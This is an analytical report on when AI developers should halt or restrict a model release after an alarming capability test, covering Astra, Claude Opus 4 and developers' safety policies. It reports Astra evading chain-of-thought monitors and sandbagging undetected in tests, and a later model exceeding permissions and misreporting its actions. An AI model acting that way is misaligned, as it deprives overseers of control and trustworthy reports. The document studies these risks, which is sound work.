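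The yearly chance that a lone attacker will cause an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. (These are medians from simulations, so they don't multiply exactly.) At $8.75 million per life, the 12,000 additional deaths amount to about $100 billion a year. If a halt costs $1 billion and would prevent a year of that harm, the halt threshold is 1%, so even the person whose estimate is 1.8% should halt.

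The estimate is very uncertain. Righetti's range for the added harm runs from $10 billion to $1 trillion a year, which would put the threshold from 10% to 0.1%. As with a range of priors, the threshold should use the average, which a few very high values pull well above the median. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about $270 billion, and the threshold falls to about 0.4%.

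Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's estimates. In their median estimates, the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. That would roughly halve his estimate of the added harm. The reviewers had read his draft before giving their own numbers, so their rough agreement with him is weaker support for his estimates than it looks.

The $100 billion is the yearly harm if AI systems reach this level and nobody adds safeguards. To get the *H* of a single release, a developer has to adjust it for how long the model would be available, what its safeguards would stop, and whether people can already get the same help elsewhere. The figure also leaves out chemical weapons and attacks by larger groups, which would raise it.

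*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much harm AI would add through hacking. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the yearly number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm each success does. It then subtracts the harm that would happen without AI, which it estimates at about $500 billion a year. On its figures, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. The baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the added harm changes in proportion, from about $14 billion to $136 billion. If a halt cost $1 billion, the threshold would be between 0.7% and 7%.

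Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, and they warn against using the calculation alone to decide on a release. They also leave out what defenders gain from the same model. Almost three quarters of the added harm comes from phishing and other simple attacks, which defenders' own AI may be good at stopping. If it stopped all of these attacks, about $18 billion a year in added harm would remain, close to the $20 billion in the example.

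### When a halt prevents only part of the harm

The basic rule assumes that a halt prevents all of *H*, but stopping a release does not prevent theft or harm from internal use. If a halt prevents only a fraction *f* of the harm, the threshold becomes D/(f × H). In the example, the threshold rises from 5% to 12.5% if *f* is 40%, and to 20% if *f* is 25%. In the second case, the person who puts the probability at 15% should no longer halt, but should still prefer the hold to releasing. Counting only the harm that a halt could prevent, the hold has an expected cost of $0.36 billion, compared with $0.77 billion for releasing.

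Stopping development can increase the danger if people keep using the existing model meanwhile. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses during a rapid run-up to very powerful AI. A one-month pause at the start improves the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 12% in relative terms, because what safety researchers learn protects every later model. By month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little later risk is left for new knowledge to reduce. An early pause helps about twice as much if the company moves computing power from building stronger models to safety research.

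A halt may also prevent little harm if rivals release similar models. Suppose a competitor will release a model with the same ability in three months, and the harm would build up evenly over a year. A halt then prevents only a quarter of the harm. Developers have written this reasoning into their policies. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI considers "marginal risk", meaning the risk its model adds given what others do, and that Google DeepMind thinks its measures protect society only if other companies take similar ones.

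The argument is sound for a single company but can mislead when several companies use it at once. If two companies both have a dangerous model, each can argue that halting would achieve nothing because the other will release. Both then release, although a joint halt would have prevented all the harm. A company should also check its evidence about what the rival's model can do. If its experts find the ability hard to believe in their own model, they have no good reason to assume that a competitor's model has it.

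Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing through the most dangerous period of AI development. Without a common rule, they get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that binds all three stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, and the model concerns the speed of development rather than a single release. Even so, it suggests that restraint by one company helps, but much less than an agreement would.

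Gan's companies race partly because each bears only a share of the danger it creates. This also distorts a halt threshold. If a developer would pay for only a tenth of the $20 billion, through lawsuits and lost customers, its private threshold is 50% instead of 5%, and it will release the model at 15%. Its estimate of *D* may also overstate the loss to society, because some of the sales it loses will go to a competitor. Even a company that calculates honestly will therefore tend to release too readily if it uses its own costs, which is a reason for outsiders to supply or check the figures.

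### Releases that nobody can undo, and releases in stages

Suppose a year of public access to a model on the developer's own servers would cause the $20 billion of harm, but the developer would notice and withdraw the model after three months. *H* is then $5 billion and the threshold is 20%. If the developer instead publishes the weights, the harm may continue for three years, until defences catch up. *H* is then $60 billion, the threshold is 1.7%, and even the person who put the probability at 1.8% should halt. Published weights may also do more harm per year, since users can retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

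*D* should also include the harm that delay causes. If defenders would use the model to prevent $3 billion of damage during the halt, *D* rises from $1 billion to $4 billion and the threshold rises from 5% to 20%.

But defenders don't need a public release to benefit. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release, according to Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*. They model attackers and defenders as racing over each software flaw. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. If both sides get a new model on the same day, the attacker still has the advantage of fewer steps. If defenders get it first, they can patch flaws while attackers are still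 using the previous generation.

In their model, giving defenders early access is better for both defenders and the developer than immediate public release or no release. The reliability of this finding depends on a panel of language models' estimates of how capable each side would be, and on the assumption that early access reaches only defenders.

In practice, some criminals will probably get access by stealing accounts or posing as defenders. Suppose 5% of the harm still occurs as a result, and early access for vetted defenders reduces the cost of a halt from $1 billion to $0.4 billion. The expected cost of restricted access, in billions of dollars, is then 0.4 + *p*. That is cheaper than a full release when *p* is above about 2%, and cheaper than a full halt when *p* is below 60%. Restricted access would therefore be the cheapest option for most of the probabilities that people argue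 over after a surprising result. A developer would have to check how much harm still gets through, though. On Anterola and colleagues' much higher estimate of harm, a restricted release would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of public access to keep the added harm under $1 billion a year.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

If *H* is large enough, D/H falls below any probability that an honest person would give. When *H* is $10 trillion, the threshold is 0.01%. Few people would put the chance that a new model has some catastrophic ability below that, so the rule seems to forbid every release, even before a test has found anything.

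The mistake is often in *H*. It should be the average harm if the model has the ability, and most models with a dangerous ability would not cause the worst disaster anyone can describe. If the ability would lead to a $10 trillion catastrophe one time in 1,000, that risk adds $10 billion to *H*. Delay can also have remote catastrophic effects, and anyone who counts the remote harms of release has to count these too. For example, a model held back for a year might have found the flaw that a hostile state later uses to shut down a power grid.

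If *H* really is $10 trillion, the rule requires more testing before release, but not necessarily a permanent ban. Three independent negative results from the example test would reduce the probability from 1% to about 0.001%, well under the threshold. But tests can share a blind spot. If there is a 1% chance that every available test would miss the ability, perhaps because the model fails on purpose, no number of negative results can bring the probability much below 0.01%. For harm this large, developers may need safeguards that work even if the tests are wrong.

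The objection is strongest when nobody can estimate the probability. Righetti acknowledges that without long experience of an event, it is hard to tell a one-in-1,000 yearly chance from a one-in-10,000 chance. Multiplying such a guess by a guess about costs in the trillions of dollars produces a number that nobody should act on. But a positive result from a test with known error rates puts most people's estimates far above that range, as it does for the person at 15%.

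### False-alarm fatigue

At 15%, about five out of six halts will be needless. Staff who repeatedly lose launches to false alarms may stop reporting odd results, and managers may stop listening. Sherman Kent had the same fear about intelligence analysts who always report the worst an enemy could do.

The rule can include this cost. Suppose each false alarm makes the company less willing to act on later warnings, and this does $0.5 billion of damage. Halting then costs 1 + 0.5(1 − p) billion dollars, and the threshold rises from 5% to 7.3%. If the damage were as large as the cost of the halt itself, the threshold would be 9.5%. The person who puts the probability at 15% would still choose to halt rather than release at once, so fatigue is a reason to raise the threshold somewhat but a poor reason to ignore this result.

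A second test prevents more fatigue than a higher threshold does. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 models have the ability.

| | Needless halts | Correct halts | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt after one positive | 495 | 90 | 10 |
| Hold after one positive, halt after two | 25 | 81 | 19 |

The second test raises the share of halts that are justified from less than one in six to about three in four. It also allows nine additional dangerous releases, so a developer facing a very large *H* might prefer to halt after the first positive, or to look for a more sensitive second test.

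Needless holds are also evidence about the test. If each hold had a 15% chance of being justified, the chance of 20 needless ones in a row would be about 4%. After such a run, evaluators should suspect that the false-alarm rate is higher than they thought or that the prior was too high, and recalculate rather than keep quoting a 15% figure that everyone privately ignores.

### Invented numbers

A sceptic may object that nobody knows *D* or *H*, so the formula only makes guesswork look scientific. Medical research gives this objection some support. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that several attempts have not yet produced a consensus on the best way to determine a therapeutic threshold.

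AI developers have struggled too. *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (Duvenaud, 2024) describes a team at Anthropic that tried to work out what combined level of hacking, planning and social engineering ability would make a model dangerous. The team couldn't defend its answers. For a new set of tests, it measured how the model behaved in single interactions, simulated a year of use with hundreds of thousands of interactions, and worked backwards to the test score at which that year would become too risky. Duvenaud called the tests a step in the right direction but still "toy" in some important sense.

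However, a developer's decision implies numbers even if nobody writes them down. A developer that releases a model at a 15% probability, when a halt would cost $1 billion, is acting as if the harm would be less than $6.5 billion. Stating that figure lets other people ask whether it is plausible for that ability.

The numbers also don't have to be precise if the decision stays the same across their plausible range. This table gives the halt threshold for different costs.

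| Cost of a halt | Harm of $5bn | Harm of $20bn | Harm of $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5bn | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| $1bn | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| $4bn | 80% | 20% | 4% |

Someone who puts the probability at 15% should halt in six of the nine cases, and someone who puts it at 1.8% should halt in two. If the developer is confident that the harm would be at least $20 billion and the halt would cost no more than $1 billion, the person at 15% doesn't need better figures to decide. If the plausible range includes some cases that favor halting and some that don't, the developer knows which number to investigate. The cost of a short delay is usually the easiest to estimate, since the company has its own sales forecasts.

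### Disputed priors

When panel members disagree about the prior, they can often still agree on an action, as with the interim hold. If they can't, someone has to combine their views, most simply by averaging their priors and giving more weight to members with better records. A panel split evenly between 1% and 0.1% has an average prior of 0.55%. One positive result raises that to 9%, so a panel that had to choose between halting and releasing should halt, even though half its members would release.

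Averaging the two members' final answers, 15% and 1.8%, would give slightly less, about 8.6%. This figure is lower because a positive result is also evidence that the member with the higher prior was closer to the truth, and averaging the final answers ignores that.

An average can still hide a minority's well-founded warning. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If the committee acts on the highest probability of harm that any member gives, it can never underestimate the danger. But then one member with an absurd theory could block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore weight each theory by its probability given the evidence so far.

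One of their methods multiplies each theory's plausibility by the probability of harm it gives, then picks the theory with the highest product. They prove that, with enough independent observations from an unchanging source, the true probability of harm is no higher than the one this theory gives. The other method does not need the observations to be independent. It ranks the theories from most to least plausible and divides each theory's plausibility by the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it. It drops any theory for which the result is below a chosen cut-off, then takes the highest probability of harm among the rest. Both guarantees require the correct theory to have a prior probability above zero.

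Bengio and colleagues designed these methods to block dangerous actions by a running AI system, but a release panel could use the same idea. Suppose the panel considers three views of a test result.

| View | Plausibility | Chance that the ability is present |
|---|---|---|
| The test is faulty | 50% | 2% |
| The test is roughly as good as claimed | 45% | 15% |
| The test understates the model | 5% | 60% |

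The weighted average is about 11%. The first method uses the middle view and gives 15%. The second also gives 15% if the cut-off is 10%, because the last view has only 5% of the total plausibility and is excluded. If the cut-off is 4%, the last view is included and the result rises to 60%. With a halt threshold of 20%, the panel would halt only if it used the second method with the 4% cut-off.

Bengio and colleagues found in an experiment that the cut-off therefore matters a great deal. A simulated player chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown payoffs, and the game "exploded", killing the player, if a payoff was too high. With a very low cut-off, the safeguard rejected almost every option, so the player rarely died but earned little. With a high cut-off, the safeguard rarely rejected anything and the player often died. With a cut-off in between, it performed about as well as a safeguard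 that used the plain average. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem.

For a decision about money and delay, the average is the natural choice because it gives the lowest expected cost if its weights are right. The cautious bound is more useful as a check before an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. A panel that uses the bound should choose the cut-off before the test.

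## What developers' rules say about uncertain results, and how they were applied

A developer can calculate whether to halt a release from the probability that the model is dangerous and the harm that would result from wrongly halting or wrongly releasing it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies contain no such calculation, but they do address whether the company must show that a model is dangerous before restricting it, or show that it isn't before releasing it.

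### The "cannot rule out" rule

A developer can wait to strengthen its safeguards until tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, it strengthens them unless tests show that the model lacks the ability. Both approaches lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear. After a surprising result, the evidence is usually unclear, and only the "cannot rule out" rule then requires stronger safeguards.

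Anthropic followed the "cannot rule out" rule in 2025. That year's version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let it release a model with its ordinary protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the company's capability thresholds. Anthropic explained at the time that the stricter protections were mandatory for any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet determined to be far enough below one.

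Taken literally, the rule would cover every model, because no evidence can bring a probability down to zero. "Ruled out" has to mean "improbable enough", so the rule implies a halt threshold at the highest probability the company would still call "ruled out". If the company would use that phrase for an ability with a 5% probability but not a 6% one, its threshold is about 5%. Someone who puts the probability at 15% after a positive test should then apply the stricter safeguards, and someone who puts it at 1.8% need not. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies what probability counts as "ruled out".

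A very low threshold is easier to defend for adding safeguards than for halting a release. In the earlier example, a halt cost $1 billion, a dangerous release did $20 billion of harm, and the threshold was 5%. If the company could instead release the model with safeguards that cost $0.1 billion and prevent 90% of the harm, adding them would be worthwhile at any probability of danger above 0.1/(0.9 × 20), or about 0.6%.

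The rule also gives developers a reason to test well. If a company has to act only on proof of danger, a weak test benefits the company, because a model that nobody has tested properly counts as safe. Under "cannot rule out", only a sensitive test can clear a model. Suppose a company starts with a 30% probability that its model has the dangerous ability, and has two tests that each give false alarms 5% of the time. A negative result from a test that detects the ability 90% of the time lowers the probability to about 4%. A negative result from one that detects it half the time lowers the probability only to about 18%, and the company still has to apply the safeguards.

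In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, because it had promised one for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

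### Precautions over biology in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that Claude Opus 4 was such a model.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work. It was better at tasks about acquiring a virus, and experts who probed it found its behaviour more worrying. Some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, which came out at the same time, improved less, and Anthropic released it under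 the older ASL-2 protections.

None of this showed that a beginner could make a weapon with the model's help. But if the task scores were three times as likely from a model that could give such help as from one that couldn't, and the experts' findings were another four times as likely, a sceptic who began by putting the chance at 2% should have raised it to about 20%. These ratios are invented, but they are modest for tests of these kinds. A sceptic at 20% can still think the model is probably harmless, but can hardly claim to have ruled out the danger.

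Anthropic had prepared for this outcome. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had established that they were necessary, partly to practice running them. That preparation made it much easier to be cautious. A company that gets an alarming result before it has built its safeguards must either delay the launch or find a reason to dismiss the result.

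Separate AI systems, called classifiers, read users' requests and the model's answers and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past the safeguards. To make theft harder, it limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model's weights, which are so large that stealing them would take a lot of time or bandwidth. It accepted that these measures would moderately increase computing costs and wrongly block some questions.

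Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know Claude Opus 4 was risky, and could return to ASL-2 if further tests showed the model did not need the stricter standard. By July 2026 the company's policy was to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. Nobody has established whether Claude Opus 4 needed them, and the later laboratory trial of beginners was too small to settle the question.

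OpenAI took a similar precaution in June 2025, when its models were approaching its High threshold for biology. It announced plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and additional security controls. Fourteen months later, OpenAI cited this as a precedent after a more surprising result in cybersecurity.

### The Astra decision

OpenAI had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026 but had never classed one as Critical. In early August, internal tests over a few days showed that Astra, a model still in development, was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Based on those results and expert assessments, the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It announced this publicly the next day.

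Before finding out whether the result was right, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limits on network access and better encryption of the weights. It began using systems that monitor Astra's written reasoning during training and testing and alert staff to risky actions. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

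To check whether Astra had got its perfect ExploitBench score from memory, OpenAI then tested it on 20 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. All 20 had been disclosed between June and August. If Astra had relied on memory, it should have lost most of its advantage over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Instead, it got the browser to run commands of its choosing far more often than Sol did, and produced much less text.

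Twenty flaws are a small sample, and a recent disclosure might still have reached the model. But during this test Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers, who could check for themselves that they were real. In the expert-led assessments, Astra attacked a hardened browser and also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

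An invented calculation shows how the evidence might have built up for someone who started with a probability of 5%. The likelihood ratios roughly follow the earlier ranking of tests, and each is adjusted for the items above it.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of Critical ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | | 5% |
| Perfect score on public flaws | 4 | 17% |
| Strong results on recent flaws | 10 | 68% |
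| Working exploits in expert-led tests | 50 | 99% |

In the earlier example, an estimate of 17% favoured a hold for further testing, which is roughly what OpenAI did. OpenAI's own estimate on 7 August may have been higher, since it already had some expert assessments. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

One could still question that finding, because the definition of Critical requires unaided exploits across "many" hardened systems, or new kinds of attack developed from a general goal. OpenAI described successes against a browser and an operating system in expert-led tests. It chose the stricter classification despite the remaining doubt, which was cautious as long as the company then applied the corresponding safeguards.

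### What changed between the alarm and the release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. By then the company was more confident that the model was dangerous, so the case for release depended entirely on the safeguards.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also added monitoring that could stop a task partway through.

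Better refusals would not have been enough. Suppose, crudely, that harm is proportional to the share of requests the model doesn't refuse, and that Astra would otherwise have refused as often as Sol. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of nearly five, but in the invented calculation the probability of Critical ability rose from 17% to 99%, a factor of nearly six. The expected harm from giving everyone full access would therefore have been slightly higher in September than in August. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

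The release therefore depended on access restrictions and monitoring. In the earlier example, restricted access cost $0.4 billion and a full halt cost $1 billion. If a company is 99% sure that the model has the ability, restricted access costs less than a halt only if less than about 3% of the $20 billion in harm still occurs. OpenAI said that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it did not estimate the remaining harm in its announcements.

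Monitoring the model's written reasoning had also become a less reliable safeguard. OpenAI reported at the release that Astra could control this reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, the monitors did not catch it, and when told to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade them. Astra was following instructions in these tests, and OpenAI's other tests indicated that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, the company that found this weakness had also judged how dangerous Astra was and whether its safeguards were adequate.

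### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic decided, based on what it expected to happen, that it had crossed its threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reaches this threshold if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress in AI abilities doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research.

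Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, training becomes nine times as effective. A year at double speed would make it 81 times as effective. Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI, and counts the threshold as met if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" such a doubling.

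Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR compared it with the private version, which was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

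METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR had already objected, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that the argument in Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

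METR's own measurement was very close to the threshold of two. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. This is only a rough guide, because METR's comparison period does not exactly match the one in Anthropic's policy.

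At 40%, the burden of proof settles the question, because a company could neither rule out having crossed the threshold nor show that it had. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Under its 2026 policy, the acceleration threshold counts as met only if the company determines that it has been met. Experts who had seen the evidence disagreed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' later assessment, thought it looked as if the company had crossed it.

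Anthropic announced its decision in a document for investors. It had warned them on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. The next day it said that the company had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

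Acting on a forecast avoids the delay of waiting for results, since benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after the company has done that research. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast, especially a confidential one. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

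Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold the methods, but a weaker one to withhold a bare forecast, such as the rate of progress the company expects by a certain date, which people could later compare with what happened.

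Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to halt anything. Under the 2026 policy, it plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and publish its findings for outside review. The same policy recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, including protection against the company's own chief executive misusing its models. Anthropic declined to commit to these measures unless other developers adopt them too.

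### Releases that companies held back

Several of the delays in 2026 began after a company decided that its safeguards, or a model's behaviour, were not good enough.

| What the company held back | Main reason | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some model training, for two weeks in summer | The Hugging Face incident and early signs of Astra's ability | More secure training systems |
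| OpenAI: some internal work on Astra, from August | Critical ability not ruled out | Compliance with stricter controls |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, in September | The model did not stay reliably within its authorised tasks | None announced |
| Anthropic: public release and full internal use of a new model, for six weeks from 30 November | Safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions not yet good enough | Satisfactory progress by January |

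GPT-6.1 Astra shows that improving a model in one respect can make it less safe in another. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the company wants a model to persist at difficult tasks but also stay within its permissions. The new model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, but it did not stay within its permissions well enough or report its actions accurately enough.

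Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the six-week delay in an essay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company had found that its misuse classifiers fell short of the standard it thought more capable models required. Anthropic also limited employees' use of the model while it strengthened its monitoring, so the hold addressed risks from internal use as well as from public release. Amodei said the company might extend the delay in January. Anthropic has also given staff from METR and two other organisations access to its models similar to its own employees' access.

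Anthropic made clear in April 2026 that it could pause development whenever it considered this appropriate, even if its policy did not require a pause. That freedom lets a company act on a worry that no written threshold covers. It also means that outsiders cannot use the policy to predict whether the company will act next time.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can show it complies by signing the Act's code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria.

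The July 2025 code comes close to making "cannot rule out" a general rule. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, so unresolved doubt counts against release. Their judgement must include a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, with first reports due within two to fifteen days depending on the harm.

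The code does not set the size of the margin, and Anthropic's experience shows why that would be hard. The company's first policy, in 2023, included a numerical buffer that required tests to remain informative while the computing power behind a model grew sixfold. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that no available technique could predict such a buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

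California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is mainly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they assess them, including for models they use only internally. The state doesn't set the thresholds or require a safety margin. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. An alarming test score doesn't by itself count as an incident, but developers must regularly send the state summaries of the risks they find in internal use.

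A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The maximum fine is a thousandth of what the halt cost in the earlier example, so the fine alone would hardly change a company's decision. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break. Anthropic has written a separate framework for legal compliance. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that this framework contains no binding rules on internal use.

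### Whether the rules constrain anyone

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, many of which they took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development and often left unclear who could make or veto the decision.

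These scores measure what companies had written by 2025, not what they did. OpenAI's framework was vague about likelihood, yet the company responded to the Astra result within days. A company that matched its best peer on each criterion would have scored 54%, so some of the vagueness was avoidable.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends rough commitments that companies can try out and improve. Mature risk management could take decades to develop, and models are advancing much faster. Karnofsky suggests judging companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. This is a good argument for publishing a policy before all its details are right. It is not a reason for a company that says it "cannot rule out" an ability to omit a rough probability that the model has it, since the company could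 revise that estimate as easily as the rest of the policy.

Revision can weaken a policy as well as improve it. Anthropic promised in 2023 that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define ASL-4, the next level of protection. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without defining ASL-4 in the detail it had promised. The company replied that it had replaced the old scheme in October 2024 and that its current policy did define the abilities that would call for ASL-4. On 14 May 2025, shortly before the release, Anthropic also stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It called the change minor, but the change made the standard easier to meet.

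Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped its ability to make them safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense for the company to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the main effect is that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if another company has already released one, and reports that many observers considered this a broken commitment.

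*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, answers that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about a company's constraints is better than promises it won't keep, but that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic and its competitors behave. Both points are fair, but people who had relied on the pledge lost a protection they might have needed in the same competitive conditions that led the company to drop it.

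A company could make such changes easier to judge by assessing its current model under both the old and new rules and publishing both results. If the model passes under both, the revision is probably minor. If it passes only under the new rules, the company has in effect raised its halt threshold and should have to explain why. Since SB 53 already requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, this would add little work.

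Companies also judge their own evidence, and TIME noted in 2025 that nobody outside Anthropic decided whether it was complying with its policy. Outside access has improved since then. METR compared Anthropic's public and private claims, which a reader of the public report could not have done, and published its disagreement. But METR worked by invitation, and Anthropic controlled what METR could reveal. A reviewer working under such limits can tell the public that a company's conclusion is doubtful, but often can't show them why.

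Other critics think companies and researchers are already too alarmed. CBS News reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", and that President Trump called such worries a "hoax". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accepted that some caution was warranted but thought the warnings were turning into a panic. Opponents of a slowdown also argue that restricting AI research would let China overtake the United States.

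That argument applies more to long halts in development than to classifiers or a delay of a few weeks. Sacks wanted companies to manage the risks themselves, as OpenAI did with Astra. In that case, the early warning proved correct within a month. But precautions have drawbacks even when the warning is right. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including work by people defending computer systems.

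As models get closer to more thresholds, a company may be unable to rule out a dangerous ability in any new model. A warning that it "cannot rule out" the ability would then no longer distinguish a 6% chance from a 60% one. The company might release a model with extra classifiers if the chance were 6%, but keep it from the public until the safeguards had passed outside tests if the chance were 60%.
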